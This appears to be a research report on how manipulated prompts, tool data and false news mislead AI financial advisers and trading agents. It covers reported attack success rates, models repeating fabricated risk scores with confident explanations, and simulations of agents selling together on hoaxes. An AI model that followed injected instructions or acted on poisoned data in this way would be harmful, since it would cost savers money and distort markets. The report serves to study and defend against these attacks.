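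The instructions given to the chatbot moved about 30 in every 100 participants from the right choice to the wrong one. An attacker who could edit a bank's system prompt would have the same influence over all its customers. The effect would probably be smaller outside a laboratory, because people can compare fees elsewhere, ask a relative or delay the decision. However, most participants sent the chatbot only one message, which gives little reason to think savers would question its advice closely.

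### Corrupted data and a reassuring score

An attacker may be able to manipulate a model's advice by altering the data it reads, without changing its instructions. *Sell Me This Stock* (2026) tested advice from eight language models that looked up market data through tools. The researchers replayed 23-turn conversations, with each turn made up of a customer message and a reply. They ran each conversation once with clean data and once with altered data, which included false risk scores for shares.

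With the altered data, between 65% and 99% of turns produced recommendations that did not match the customer's stated tolerance for risk. All eight models failed in this way. In 80% of the cases where a model cited a risk score, it repeated the false number exactly. Claude Sonnet noticed something wrong in about 2% of turns, but went on to make the same recommendations. (Another version of the abstract says that no turn pushed back at all.)

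The customer would have had little warning, because models often described high-risk shares in words that suggested they were safe. This happened from 14% of the time for a small Qwen model to 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger model wrote more convincing explanations, but based them on false evidence.

The standard measure of recommendation quality barely moved. This measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain or NDCG, gives each item on a ranked list a relevance score r and counts items near the top more heavily:

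DCG = r₁/log₂(2) + r₂/log₂(3) + r₃/log₂(4) + …

NDCG divides the total by the highest total that any order of the best items could reach, so a perfect list scores 1.

Suppose a cautious saver asks for three technology shares, and any technology share has a relevance of 1. A list of three large, stable companies totals 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, the maximum, so it scores 1. A list of three speculative companies that have never made a profit also scores 1, because they are all technology shares and the formula includes nothing about the saver.

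*Sell Me This Stock* calls this evaluation blindness and proposes a version of the measure that accounts for suitability. One simple way is to give unsuitable shares a relevance of 0. If the first two shares on the list are too risky and the third is suitable, the score falls to 0.5/2.13, or about 0.23. A firm that monitors its assistant only with the ordinary measure would see a normal score throughout an attack.

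Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, found a similar gap with no false data. Across 120 scenarios, Ferraz checked how often advice agreed with a reference recommendation and whether the customer could carry it out, given their portfolio and the fees. The adviser with the highest agreement (0.94) gave advice that broke those constraints in 42% of its runs.

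*Sell Me This Stock* also examined where the models went wrong. Falsifying only the current turn's data caused 95% of the violations, so false memories built up over a long conversation were not the main cause. Patterns inside the model differed between deliberate manipulation and random errors, so the model carried some information about the attack but did not use it.

Asking a model to check its own answer failed because the check relied on the same false data. Comparing the data with what the model had learned in training detected the contamination much more reliably, in 99% to 100% of turns on one leading model, but the recommendations were no more suitable afterwards.

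The attack requires control of the data that the tools return. The recorded customers couldn't object, as a real customer might when an adviser suddenly suggests a speculative share. But where one data vendor supplies many brokers, the experiment gives good reason to expect their assistants to fail together, even if each broker uses a different model.

### Which investments could move

Retail advice moves a price only if the extra orders are large compared with normal trading. A rough measure is

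extra orders ÷ normal trading = (users × share who ask × share who buy × amount) ÷ daily trading

Suppose an assistant has 2 million users. On one day, 1% of them ask for an investment idea, and 10% of those spend $2,000 each on the stock it suggests. Their orders total $4 million. If the stock belongs to a large company whose shares trade $10 billion a day, that is 0.04% of normal trading, and nobody would notice. But it is four times the usual volume for a small company whose shares trade $1 million a day, and the price would probably jump.

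The same $4 million would have almost no effect on share prices if it went into an index fund. In a fund that tracks the whole American market, a company that made up 0.01% of the market would receive $400 of it. Someone who steered savers from one such fund to an equivalent with higher fees could cost them a lot over thirty years, but would hardly affect share prices, since both funds hold the same companies.

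Gradual saving also limits the damage. Many people invest a fixed amount each month and rarely look at what they already own, so a false recommendation that lasted a week would affect only a small part of their savings. AI agents that can sell existing holdings without asking the owner would weaken this protection.

There is some evidence that chatbots already affect trading across the market. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) compares 21 ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day over the previous five trading days. Retail investors traded 5.6% less during the outages, and share prices were about 9% less volatile. Investors' opinions also seemed to diverge more, which Xiaoxue He takes as a sign that ChatGPT makes people think and trade alike.

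The study has no records of individual accounts or of what anyone asked ChatGPT. Professional traders also lost access at the same moments, so some of the calm may have come from them. Trading alike isn't always harmful. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research suggesting that ChatGPT has narrowed the information gap between some retail investors and professionals. But Xiaoxue He found signs of overreaction when retail investors were selling, and the effect was weaker for companies with a lot of recent news. Small companies with little news are therefore more exposed, because their shares trade less and there is less information to contradict a false story.

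Chatbots seldom suggest such companies unprompted because they tend to favour funds and well-known names, so an attacker would do better to get people to ask about a particular share. In an old fraud called pump and dump, someone buys a thinly traded share, spreads exciting stories about it and sells to the people who believe them. Today some of those people would ask a chatbot whether the stories were true. A study of 1.7 million stock questions on a Chinese AI platform, described by HEC Paris, found that investors use AI to fill gaps in what they know about a company. If the fraudster had also planted the articles that the chatbot finds, the chatbot's answer would reassure the victim.

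AI can also help write the stories. Hirshleifer and coauthors found that AI-written investment posts tend to become more common on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for speculative trading, after surges in retail buying. Heavier trading and larger price swings follow. This doesn't show that the posts cause the swings. On another site, AI-written articles were associated with better-informed trading.

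Crypto tokens are probably the assets most exposed to manipulated advice. Anyone can create one, many trade very little, and most have no financial accounts or analyst coverage that a chatbot could use to check a claim. They also trade all night, when fewer people are watching. A false recommendation could ruin many buyers of a small token or share, but although this would damage market integrity, it would not be a systemic risk.

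Bank deposits may be the retail asset with the most potential for systemic harm. Mills estimates that British households keep about £300 billion in low-interest accounts, and notes that AI could make deposits less stable by helping people move them. Most of the time, that would earn savers more interest. But banks lend out most of what they take in, so a false report that a bank was failing, repeated by a popular assistant to millions of customers, could do more damage than any tip about a share. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day after worries about its losses spread quickly online. Most of that money belonged to companies with balances far above the insured limit. Ordinary savers have much less reason to withdraw their money in a panic, because their deposits are usually insured in full.

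## How would it spread through institutional models and trading agents?

Professional investors control far more money than the savers who ask chatbots for tips, and they already use software for much of their reading. A false story could affect a fund's trades through a news score, a research note or a trading agent.

### What institutions use AI for

News scoring is the use closest to a trade. A model reads a headline, works out which company it concerns, and gives it a score between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good). A quantitative fund, which trades by statistical rules, can combine these scores with a forecast based on past prices. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built such a system for testing. Its signal for each stock was

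signal = w × expected price change + (1 − w) × average news score over seven days

where w is the weight given to the price forecast. The system bought the stock if the signal was high enough, bet against it if the signal was low enough, and otherwise held cash. Nobody had to read the headline.

Research desks use language models to summarise company filings and draft reports. An analyst normally reads the draft but may not read all of its sources. A false claim could pass from an article into a summary, then into a profit forecast, and reach a portfolio manager who does not know where it came from.

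Risk models estimate how much a portfolio could lose, and many funds use them to decide how much of each stock to hold. Suppose a fund sets its holding by dividing a risk budget of $1 million by a stock's volatility, a measure of how much its price varies. At a volatility of 20%, it holds $5 million of the stock. If a corrupted estimate puts volatility at 40%, the fund sells half its holding, even though nobody recommended selling. Most of these models are statistical rather than language models, but many institutions can still depend on the same one. BlackRock, the largest asset manager, sells its risk system, Aladdin, to other asset managers, insurers and pension funds.

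In trade selection, a model ranks shares by expected return and another program turns the ranking into a list of trades. A portfolio manager usually approves the list or at least supervises the process, and the survey that Lagarde cited found few exceptions.

Little direct evidence exists on how common each use is. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 practitioners, 20 of them at asset managers and hedge funds. Thirteen used or planned to use AI to summarise research, and nine to score the mood of news. Yet 19 said AI analysis of news was at least somewhat common in their industry, so some may have overestimated what their competitors do. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through social networks. Sixteen said data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news their models use, which suggests that many firms receive it from the same few companies.

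### Agents with a brokerage account

A trading agent runs in a loop in which software collects prices, recent news and the account's holdings and puts them into a model's input. The model returns an action (buy, sell or hold) and a number of shares, and the software sends the order to a broker.

Until recently, setting up a trading agent took some technical skill. In May 2026 the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents, and Robinhood (2026) reports that over 150,000 customers have since opened accounts for them. In September it announced agents built into its app, which can trade around the clock. To set one up, a customer opens a separate account for the agent and picks OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol or Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as its model, according to 金融界's *Robinhood发布可离线自动交易的AI智能体，面向近3000万普通投资者* (2026). A planned feature would let the agent keep repeating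 an options strategy while its owner is offline.

Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that millions of customers will have access to Robinhood's trading agents. All of these customers' agents will depend on two AI companies. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, list Interactive Brokers and Public as offering similar services, although Interactive Brokers describes its version as controlled by the client.

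No public total seems to exist for the money that trading agents control. If 150,000 accounts held $2,000 each, the total would be $300 million, and at $20,000 each it would be $3 billion. Either sum is small compared with the trillions of dollars the largest asset managers run.

Professional firms reveal even less. A strategy loses value when competitors copy it, so funds keep their models, data and limits private. Wang and Saxena point out that individuals who build a profitable agent have the same reason to keep it secret. The number of agents that read the same news could therefore grow without outsiders noticing. Because of this secrecy, researchers mostly attack systems that they or other academics have built.

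A few real agents have lost money in cryptocurrency, where software can hold funds directly. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported case in which fraudulent messages led an agent to send away 55.5 ether. In another, an agent reportedly sent $442,000 to a stranger by accident, but each case affected only one wallet.

### False news against a simple agent

Wang and Saxena ran the most detailed test of information injection on trading agents. They wrote a 130-line program around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and told it to follow price trends in 15 American stocks. They recorded its decision on each stock with ordinary news, then added false information and counted the attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. The study covered about 10,000 decisions. As a check, they ran the agent 150 times without adding anything,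 and its decisions never changed.

False information had an attack success rate of 61.7%, about 4.5 times the 13.8% rate for prompt injection. Some of the injected instructions tried to misuse tools that this agent didn't have. Without those, the rate for prompt injection was 16.2%, and the ratio was about 3.8.

False reports of a specific event changed 79% of decisions, while vague claims about the mood around a stock changed 51%. Two of the false reports worked every time on all 15 stocks, but with so few stocks the true rate could be as low as 78%.

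Anyone trying to move a price needs the agents to make errors in the same direction. In a separate set of 990 trials, the researchers used false stories that imitated price-moving events, such as takeovers and regulators' decisions. Of the 543 decisions that changed, 87% became exactly the trade the story was meant to cause. In most of the others, bad news made the agent cancel a purchase but not sell, which would still help someone trying to push the price down. Only nine decisions moved in the opposite direction from the one intended.

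The share of decisions changed by false information ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. This variation came partly from what the agent would otherwise have done. False information changed 68% of decisions on the ten stocks it would have held, but 48% on the five it would have bought. The gap was widest for made-up technical indicators (statistics calculated from past prices), which changed 91% of decisions to hold but only 12% of decisions to buy, probably because the agent could also see real indicators that supported buying. However, the agent's original decision doesn't explain all of the variation, because Microsoft had the lowest rate even though it was one of the stocks the agent would have held.

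When the agent already owned a stock, the attacks never changed its decision, but it had already decided to sell, so this isn't evidence of resistance. In a smaller test on five stocks, the attacks succeeded 70% of the time when the agent's owner had instructed it to trade aggressively and 28% of the time when the owner had instructed it to be cautious.

A false story about one company affected trades in another in only 7% of trials, so an attacker would normally need a separate story for each stock. False economic data, which could affect every stock at once, changed 49% of decisions. In a test on three stocks, placing a false report among as many as 240 ordinary headlines did not change its effect. But none of those headlines contradicted the report, as a company's denial would.

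### Why the text alone can't settle it

An instruction to ignore the trading rules looks out of place in a news feed, which helps explain why prompt injection did badly. False news contains no such instruction. The agent is meant to act on reports of important events, and a false report can have the same form as a true one.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows the problem:

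odds of being false after reading = odds before reading × P(text | false) / P(text | true)

The fraction compares how likely the text would be if the story were false with how likely it would be if the story were true. If a forger can copy the style of real news, these likelihoods are about equal, and the text hardly changes the odds that the story is false. If one in every 100 dramatic reports is false, an agent that ignores all of them misses 99 true reports for every false one it avoids.

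Wang and Saxena found that removing surface signs of credibility from one false report cut its success rate from 100% to zero. The claim stayed the same, so the agent was responding to the presentation. Genuine breaking news has the same signs, so a filter that blocked reports with these signs would also stop the agent from reacting to real events.

This argument applies to an agent that has only the text, like the one in the experiment, which had no tools. Some stories are implausible even without outside evidence, and an agent with a search tool could look for an official filing or a second news outlet. But checking takes time, and the price may move before the check finishes, so traders who compete on speed have a reason to skip it.

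### Would a stronger model resist?

By October 2026, GPT-4o-mini was old and cheap. Wang and Saxena chose it because ordinary investors need a low-cost model that can check many stocks before the news is out of date. That reasoning looks weaker now that Robinhood offers GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8.

The researchers also tested four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with false items that looked like ordinary headlines. These changed between 46% and 72% of decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but it had resisted every attack when the researchers labeled the false item as adversarial. A safety test that labels its attacks can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. But these trials used only three stocks and the 12 false stories that had worked best on the original agent, so the rates are probably higher than for a typical story.

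More capable models were better at spotting contradictions. GPT-4o rejected all the made-up indicators, which conflicted with real data in its input, but accepted 93% of false reports of specific events. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of configurations, and GPT-4o did so in 44%. GPT-5 ignored the strongest false reports about two stocks in which it had no position, but the same reports reversed at least a third of its decisions on stocks it held. The test of GPT-5 covered only five attacks and five stocks.

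Newer cheap models still seem to have this problem. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold an entire holding after one false headline. They also sold after reading the fake press release that took $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, an American technology company, in 16 minutes in 2000. Judging by its name, GPT-5.6 Luna is an earlier version of one of the models Robinhood offers. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which might be more sceptical or better at asking for confirmation.

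### Other ways into a trading system

Other researchers have attacked different parts of the advisory pipeline. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tampered with an agent's own records as well as its news. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) added one-sided posts to a social media feed.

| Study | Entry point | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | False items in the news | One agent, 15 US stocks | 62% of decisions changed |
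| Rizvani and colleagues | Headlines altered on one day | News scores combined with price forecasts, 10 US stocks | Average loss of 3 to 4 percentage points of return over 14 months, 17.7 at worst |
| Yan and colleagues | False news, or the operator's own systems | Two types of agent, about 100 US stocks | Lower returns from false news, and a 61% loss from altered records |
| Na and colleagues | Web content, or the input to one agent in a team | Team of agents, four US stocks and bitcoin | 19–30% success for web content, up to 99% against the agent with the final say |
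| Sua and colleagues | Negative social media posts | Team of agents, Apple shares | Return up to 4.4 percentage points lower in one month |

Rizvani and colleagues altered headlines in ways that a human reader would not notice. Some changes stopped the model from recognising the company, and these cut annual return by an average of 3.7 percentage points. Others made good news look bad, and these cut it by an average of 3.2 points. One alteration raised the return by 4.6 points. The 17.7-point loss cited in the paper's summary was the worst result in thousands of simulations, and it came from altering one day's headlines about Tesla. It was measured over a 14-month period in which the untouched system gained 19.2%.

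One day of altered headlines can affect a trading system well beyond that day. In one example, they moved Nvidia's average news score for the day from about 0.5 to −0.9. That lowers a seven-day average by only 0.2, but the effect lasts a week and can be enough to change a trade. The system then has different cash and holdings, so its later trades differ too. Almost any disturbance might have a similar effect, so measuring how much of the loss came from the manipulation would require a comparison with random changes to one day's trades.

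The attacked system usually still made a profit, so its owners might never suspect a problem. Models built for finance were especially vulnerable. FinBERT, a small model that scores financial text, matched fewer than 1% of the altered headlines to the right company, while OpenAI's o3 matched 88%. FinBERT had also earned more than o3 on clean news, so a fund that chose its model based on past profits could choose one that is easier to manipulate.

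In *TradeTrap*, Yan and colleagues gave agents $5,000 each to trade over a month of past prices. An agent that chose its own tools gained 11.6% with real news, 7.8% without news and 5.3% with false news. A second agent, which followed fixed steps, gained 5.8% with false news. The paper describes this as close to the agent's normal gain, although its other tests put the normal gain at about 1%.

The altered records did far more damage. They listed shares that the fixed-step agent did not own, so it kept selling them. This built up a large bet on falling prices while the market rose, and the agent lost 61% of its money. An attacker would need access to the operator's systems to alter the records. The agent's bets also averaged more than six times the value of its account, which a real broker's limits should have prevented.

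Na and colleagues studied teams in which AI analysts, researchers, traders and risk managers pass work to one another. They used prices from early 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not rely on memorized prices. False articles and posts with hidden instructions made up 10% of the material from the affected source. Depending on the attack and the target, they led the team to make the trade the attacker wanted on 19% to 30% of the days when it would otherwise have done something else.

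This is well below Wang and Saxena's 62%, but Na and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced the exact trade the attacker wanted, while Wang and Saxena counted any change. Attacks also succeeded less often in some designs that used several agents. When Wang and Saxena passed the news through a chain of three agents, the success rate fell to 28%.

An attack can change a trading agent's decisions without costing its owner money. Na and colleagues' most successful attack targeted the risk manager, which made the final decision, and changed about 97% of decisions. Yet the typical change had no effect on a simulated portfolio that started with $100,000, and the average loss was $43. The simulation did not allow bets on falling prices, so an instruction to sell did nothing if the portfolio held no shares. Another attack made money on average. The owner's losses therefore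 have to be measured separately from the attack's success rate.

Sua and colleagues gave their social media agent different shares of negative posts. When 15% of the posts were negative, the team's return on Apple shares fell by 0.6 percentage points over the month, and when 75% were negative, it fell by 4.4 points. When false posts were positive or negative at random, returns rose slightly. This fits the earlier point that distortions are more dangerous when they all push in the same direction.

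The study also reports a drop of about 6 in the Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's average return with how much the return varies. Researchers usually scale the ratio up to a year, which magnifies the effect of chance when the data cover only one month. With 21 trading days, chance alone typically moves the annual figure by about √(252/21), or 3.5, so the exact size of the drop means little. The month was November 2021, which GPT-4o-mini's training data may have covered.

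### From the laboratory to a fund

A fund that accepts only licensed news would block many of the false posts in these experiments. But licensed news can also be wrong. The Emulex hoax went out through a commercial press-release service, and established financial news agencies repeated it. Funds that rely on the same licensed feed would also receive the same errors. Rizvani and colleagues do not know whether news vendors remove hidden alterations. They found that only one of four popular free tools for collecting web pages removed hidden text.

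Institutional systems also have limits that most laboratory agents lack. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviews 15 academic designs, seven of them with published code. None of the seven capped losses or position size outside the model, and none could send an order to a broker. A professional trading system would normally have both the caps and a broker connection. American rules also require brokers to check orders against preset limits before they reach an exchange. These limits should stop one runaway account, but thousands of small accounts could each place a permitted order based on the same false story.

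Some of the academic agents are too slow to trade on breaking news. TradingAgents, the most widely used design in the review, took over four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. By then, a company might have denied the story, or faster systems might already have moved the price. The faster systems are more likely to use small scoring models like FinBERT than a team of language models. A professional firm may therefore face more danger from an older model that it has used for years and no longer thinks of as AI.

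A human trader can call the company or wait, but this protection, like a loan officer's review, is weaker if the trader sees only a score. In the survey by Rizvani and colleagues, 24 of the 27 practitioners thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could lead an AI system into a wrong trade. This shows that practitioners are concerned, but not how often their own controls would fail.

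The agents that retail brokers now offer are the closest real equivalent to those in the laboratory. They can act without a person approving each trade, and their owners may supervise them only lightly. Robinhood's use of separate accounts should limit an owner's loss to the money in the agent's account, unless the agent can borrow.

Funds are less like the simulated agents, but each fund can move much more money. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, a false story led an agent to trade about $16,000, or 80% of what it could spend. A cautious $10 billion fund might shift only 0.5% of its portfolio in response to a corrupted news score, but that would be $50 million, or about what 3,125 of those agents would trade together.

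## What happens to prices when many AI systems act on the same false information?

A $50 million order moves a share's price further when fewer investors are ready to take the other side of the trade.

### Order flow, liquidity and price impact

Order flow is the balance of buying and selling over some period. If some investors want to sell 5,000 shares while others want to buy 5,000, the orders can match without changing the price. Liquidity is the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much. Market makers provide some of it. These firms continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the small gap between the two prices.

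Price impact is the change in price that trading causes. Suppose buyers are waiting to take 1,000 shares at $10.00, another 1,000 at $9.90, and so on in ten-cent steps. Someone who sells 500 shares gets $10.00 for each. If ten agents sell 500 shares each at the same moment, they use up the five highest bids, and the last shares sell for $9.60. In a busier stock, where buyers want 100,000 shares at $10.00, the same orders would leave the price unchanged.

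One-sided selling also reduces liquidity. A market maker that keeps buying builds up a holding that may lose value, and it can't tell whether the sellers know something it doesn't. It will lower the price it will pay or stop quoting, so later sales move the price further than earlier ones.

For large orders, a common rule of thumb is the square-root law, which Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, uses to simulate markets with many AI-managed portfolios:

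price change ≈ daily volatility × √(orders ÷ normal daily trading)

If a share's price typically varies by 2% a day, orders equal to 1% of a day's trading move it by about 0.2%, and orders equal to a whole day's trading move it by about 2%. Four times as many orders only double the move. However, this square-root law applies to traders who split a large order and feed it in gradually. A burst of orders within a few minutes would probably have a larger effect.

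### When agreement helps and when it harms

Agreement among traders can be harmless. If they all notice that a share is too cheap, their buying corrects the price. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when traders agree on something false.

The researchers first measured how similarly language models trade. Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios, which varied a share's recent trend, its volatility, the analysts' views and the gap between its price and its true value. The researchers averaged five answers per scenario and estimated how much of each model's trading this gap explained. They then correlated the unexplained part for all 21 pairs of models.

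The remainders were more alike in pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Ability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained between 48% and 58% of the differences among pairs, depending on the test. Sharing a company made no significant difference by itself. About half of a single model's unexplained variance was common to the group, and adding more models can't remove that part, according to the variance formula given earlier.

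The 21 pairs provide less statistical evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because each model appears in six of them. The remainders also aren't all mistakes. The calculation removed only the models' response to the price gap, so two good models that respond sensibly to an analyst's downgrade would have similar remainders.

Ross and colleagues then built a market in a single asset and ran it for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The agents saw a slightly noisy estimate of the true value, and each round's net orders moved the price.

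When the information was sound, replacing more noise traders with AI agents kept the price closer to the true value for all three models tested. When agents did all the trading, the average error was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but it traded most cautiously on gaps between the price and the true value, so it corrected the price less.

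In each round of the final experiment, every agent read eight comments claiming that the estimate of true value was 25–30% too high and instructing it to trade on a lower figure. Pricing errors now grew as agents replaced noise traders, reaching five to seven times the noise-only baseline when agents did all the trading. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with false comments only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so.

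The size of that multiple is puzzling. Noise traders know nothing about the true value, and with values of $100, $120 and $90, even a price that stayed at $100 would be wrong by an average of $10. A price that followed the false comments exactly would be wrong by $26 to $31, about three times as much. An error five to seven times the baseline would therefore put prices far below even the false value, unless the comparison uses a different baseline. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

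The design also made a bad outcome more likely. The market had no human investors who knew the company better than the agents did, and no company to deny the story. The commentary stayed unanimous for all 100 rounds, whereas most hoaxes are denied within minutes or hours. The agents started with similar holdings, so they tended to run out of cash or shares at the same time. The researchers ran each condition with false comments only three times. They also never mixed different AI models in one market, so the simulation doesn't test whether capable models from rival companies would fail together.

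Still, the mechanism depends on few of these assumptions. Agents that trade heavily on the gap between an asset's price and their estimate of its value will correct the price when the estimate is right and distort it when the estimate is wrong. Both effects grow with the agents' share of trading.

Kohli tested a less extreme case, with 20 stocks and AI agents managing 5% of the market. A five-day false signal that reached every agent lowered the overall market by about 1.2%, whether the agents ran on a few AI companies' models or on many. When the false signal affected only one company's models, the drop depended on that company's share of users, ranging from 0.19% at a 10% share to about 1.05% at an 80% share. Using several AI suppliers therefore limits the harm from one corrupted supplier, but in this model it did not reduce the harm from a false signal that reached them all.

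### How many agents would it take?

Wang and Saxena's agent had $20,000 of buying power, half of it borrowed, and traded $16,000 of it after a false story. Ten thousand agents making the same trade would place $160 million of orders, and a million would place $16 billion.

The table compares these sums with daily trading in the two made-up stocks from the discussion of retail advice, which is $10 billion for one and $1 million for the other. The estimated price moves use the square-root law with a daily volatility of 2%.

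| Agents | Total orders | Share of a day's trading, large stock | Estimated move, large stock | Share of a day's trading, small stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | $1 million | 0.01% | 0.02% | 100% |
| 10,000 | $160 million | 1.6% | 0.25% | 160 days' worth |
| 1,000,000 | $16 billion | 160% | 2.5% | 16,000 days' worth |

Orders from sixty-three agents could equal a day's trading in the small stock. At a plausible volatility of 4%, the law gives a price move of about 4%, and more if the orders arrive together. Ten thousand agents couldn't buy anywhere near $160 million of the stock. The price would rise sharply, many orders would fail, and the last buyers would pay far too much. In the large stock, the same ten thousand agents would add little to ordinary trading.

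The calculation depends on how many agents read any one feed, a number that is unknown and that Wang and Saxena decline to estimate. Robinhood customers had opened 150,000 agent accounts. If all of them had the same buying power and bought the same large stock after one story, their orders would total $2.4 billion, enough to move the price by about 1%. But owners give their agents different instructions, sources and amounts of money, and some agents would ignore the story. Bad news would prompt even less trading from agents that can sell only what they already own.

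Evidence that AI traders move together outside the laboratory is also weak. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, reports that simulated markets with up to 1,000 agents have produced bubbles. It also reports that language models herded less than people did in experiments at the Federal Reserve. None of the studies it reviews measured herding among agents in live trading.

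Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, looked for signs of common behaviour in the public filings of American funds. Funds whose advisers disclosed using AI didn't have more similar returns than other funds. Their sales overlapped slightly more in periods of stress, but the estimates were too imprecise to show a real difference. This is weak reassurance, because the disclosures don't show which model a firm uses or whether the model influences trades.

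### The episodes of 2010, 2013 and 2025

At 1:07 p.m. on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell 147 points in three minutes, according to *Manipulation and abuse on social media* (2015), and American shares briefly lost about $136 billion, or only about 1% of their value. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) reports that prices recovered about as quickly as they had fallen, once other news agencies had challenged the story.

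Many investors read the same false report from a source they trusted, but the market corrected itself within minutes. The claim was unusually easy to check because reporters were already at the White House. A false claim about fraud inside a small company might go uncorrected for hours.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena showed the false tweet from a 2013 hack to three language models that each held 300 shares. With the president's name removed, DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 99% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 96%. GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always held, usually citing a lack of confirmation. With the name left in, Gemini sold in only 28% of trials, and most of its other answers mentioned the hack or called the item a hoax. Gemini had apparently learned about the hack in training, which wouldn't help it against a new hoax. Luna's caution is more encouraging, because if some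 agents wait for confirmation, they won't all sell at once.

The false headline of April 7, 2025 had a larger effect. American shares were falling sharply after President Trump announced new tariffs, when a report spread on social media and television that he was considering a 90-day pause for every country but China. The S&P 500 had been down more than 4% early that morning, but shortly after 10 a.m. it was up more than 3%. The White House called the report fake, most of the gain vanished, and the index closed down about 0.2% for the day.

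The swing was large partly because the news, if true, would have changed the prospects of nearly every large company. The market was also already very volatile, and under the square-root law the same orders move prices more when volatility is high. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%. An agent that had learned from Monday to dismiss such headlines would have missed one of the largest daily gains in the index's history.

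The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 involved no false news. Amid worry about European government debt, an investment manager set a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the US futures regulator, values the contracts at over $4 billion and notes that buyers were already becoming scarce. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When other traders passed the contracts quickly among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

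The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, and shares briefly lost $1 trillion in value, as CNNMoney (2010) reported from the official investigation. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. The investigators described two collapses in liquidity, first in the futures market and then in individual shares.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, objected to the emphasis on one seller, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and that the market had been falling before the sale. CME had an interest in defending its market, but its figure helps in estimating the sale's effect. With 2% daily volatility, the square-root law predicts that an order of that size would move the price by about 0.2%. The rest of the fall had other causes, probably mainly the withdrawal of buyers. An estimate based on normal trading can therefore be far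 too low when buyers withdraw.

Together, a million of Wang and Saxena's agents would place orders worth about four times that sale. If they all acted within a few minutes on a day when investors were nervous, the 2.5% in the table could be much too low, even for a large stock.

### What arbitrage and trading halts can absorb

Prices recovered in 2010 and 2013 because some traders saw that prices were too low and bought. The market that Ross and colleagues built lacked this form of arbitrage, in which traders trade against a wrong price.

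Wang and Saxena included it in their own simulation of a thinly traded stock worth $100. Value traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, and bought more the further it fell. The AI agents each held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes and responded to news as the real models had in tests. Ten minutes into the hour, an attacker published a false report of a regulator's investigation.

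Without agents, the report lowered the price by 0.1%. The price fell by 5% or more in 2% of runs with 100 agents following DeepSeek's behaviour, 30% of runs with 150 agents, and 92% with 200. The 200 agents held about $6 million of shares. The same market could absorb $12 million of selling over ten minutes with a price fall of only 2.6%, but the agents sold everything within four minutes, faster than the value traders could buy.

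The price recovered within minutes. But with 400 agents, the owners lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings, because the agents sold most of their shares well below $100. Anyone who bet on a fall before publishing the report could have profited at the owners' expense. The simulation made arbitrage easier in one respect, since its value traders always knew the true value and never ran out of money. Real arbitrageurs may hesitate because, like everyone else, they can't yet tell whether the story is false.

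Exchanges can also stop trading to give people time to think. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 pauses the whole American market, though the fall of April 2013 was much smaller than that. For individual large stocks, a rule adopted after 2010 keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

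In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the false report never triggered this pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell by 8.2%. Pauses helped more in a separate test with a sudden crash that began elsewhere. The agents deepened that crash from 9.2% to 17.3% without pauses, but only to 12.9% with them.

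A trading pause helps most when it lasts long enough for someone to establish the truth. Five minutes would have been about enough in 2013, but would do little for a small company whose staff are asleep when a false story appears. Cryptocurrency markets generally have no rule requiring such pauses.

### When a brief move leaves lasting damage

A flash crash does no harm to an investor who owns shares outright and doesn't look at the price for an hour, but anyone who sells because of the fall takes a permanent loss.

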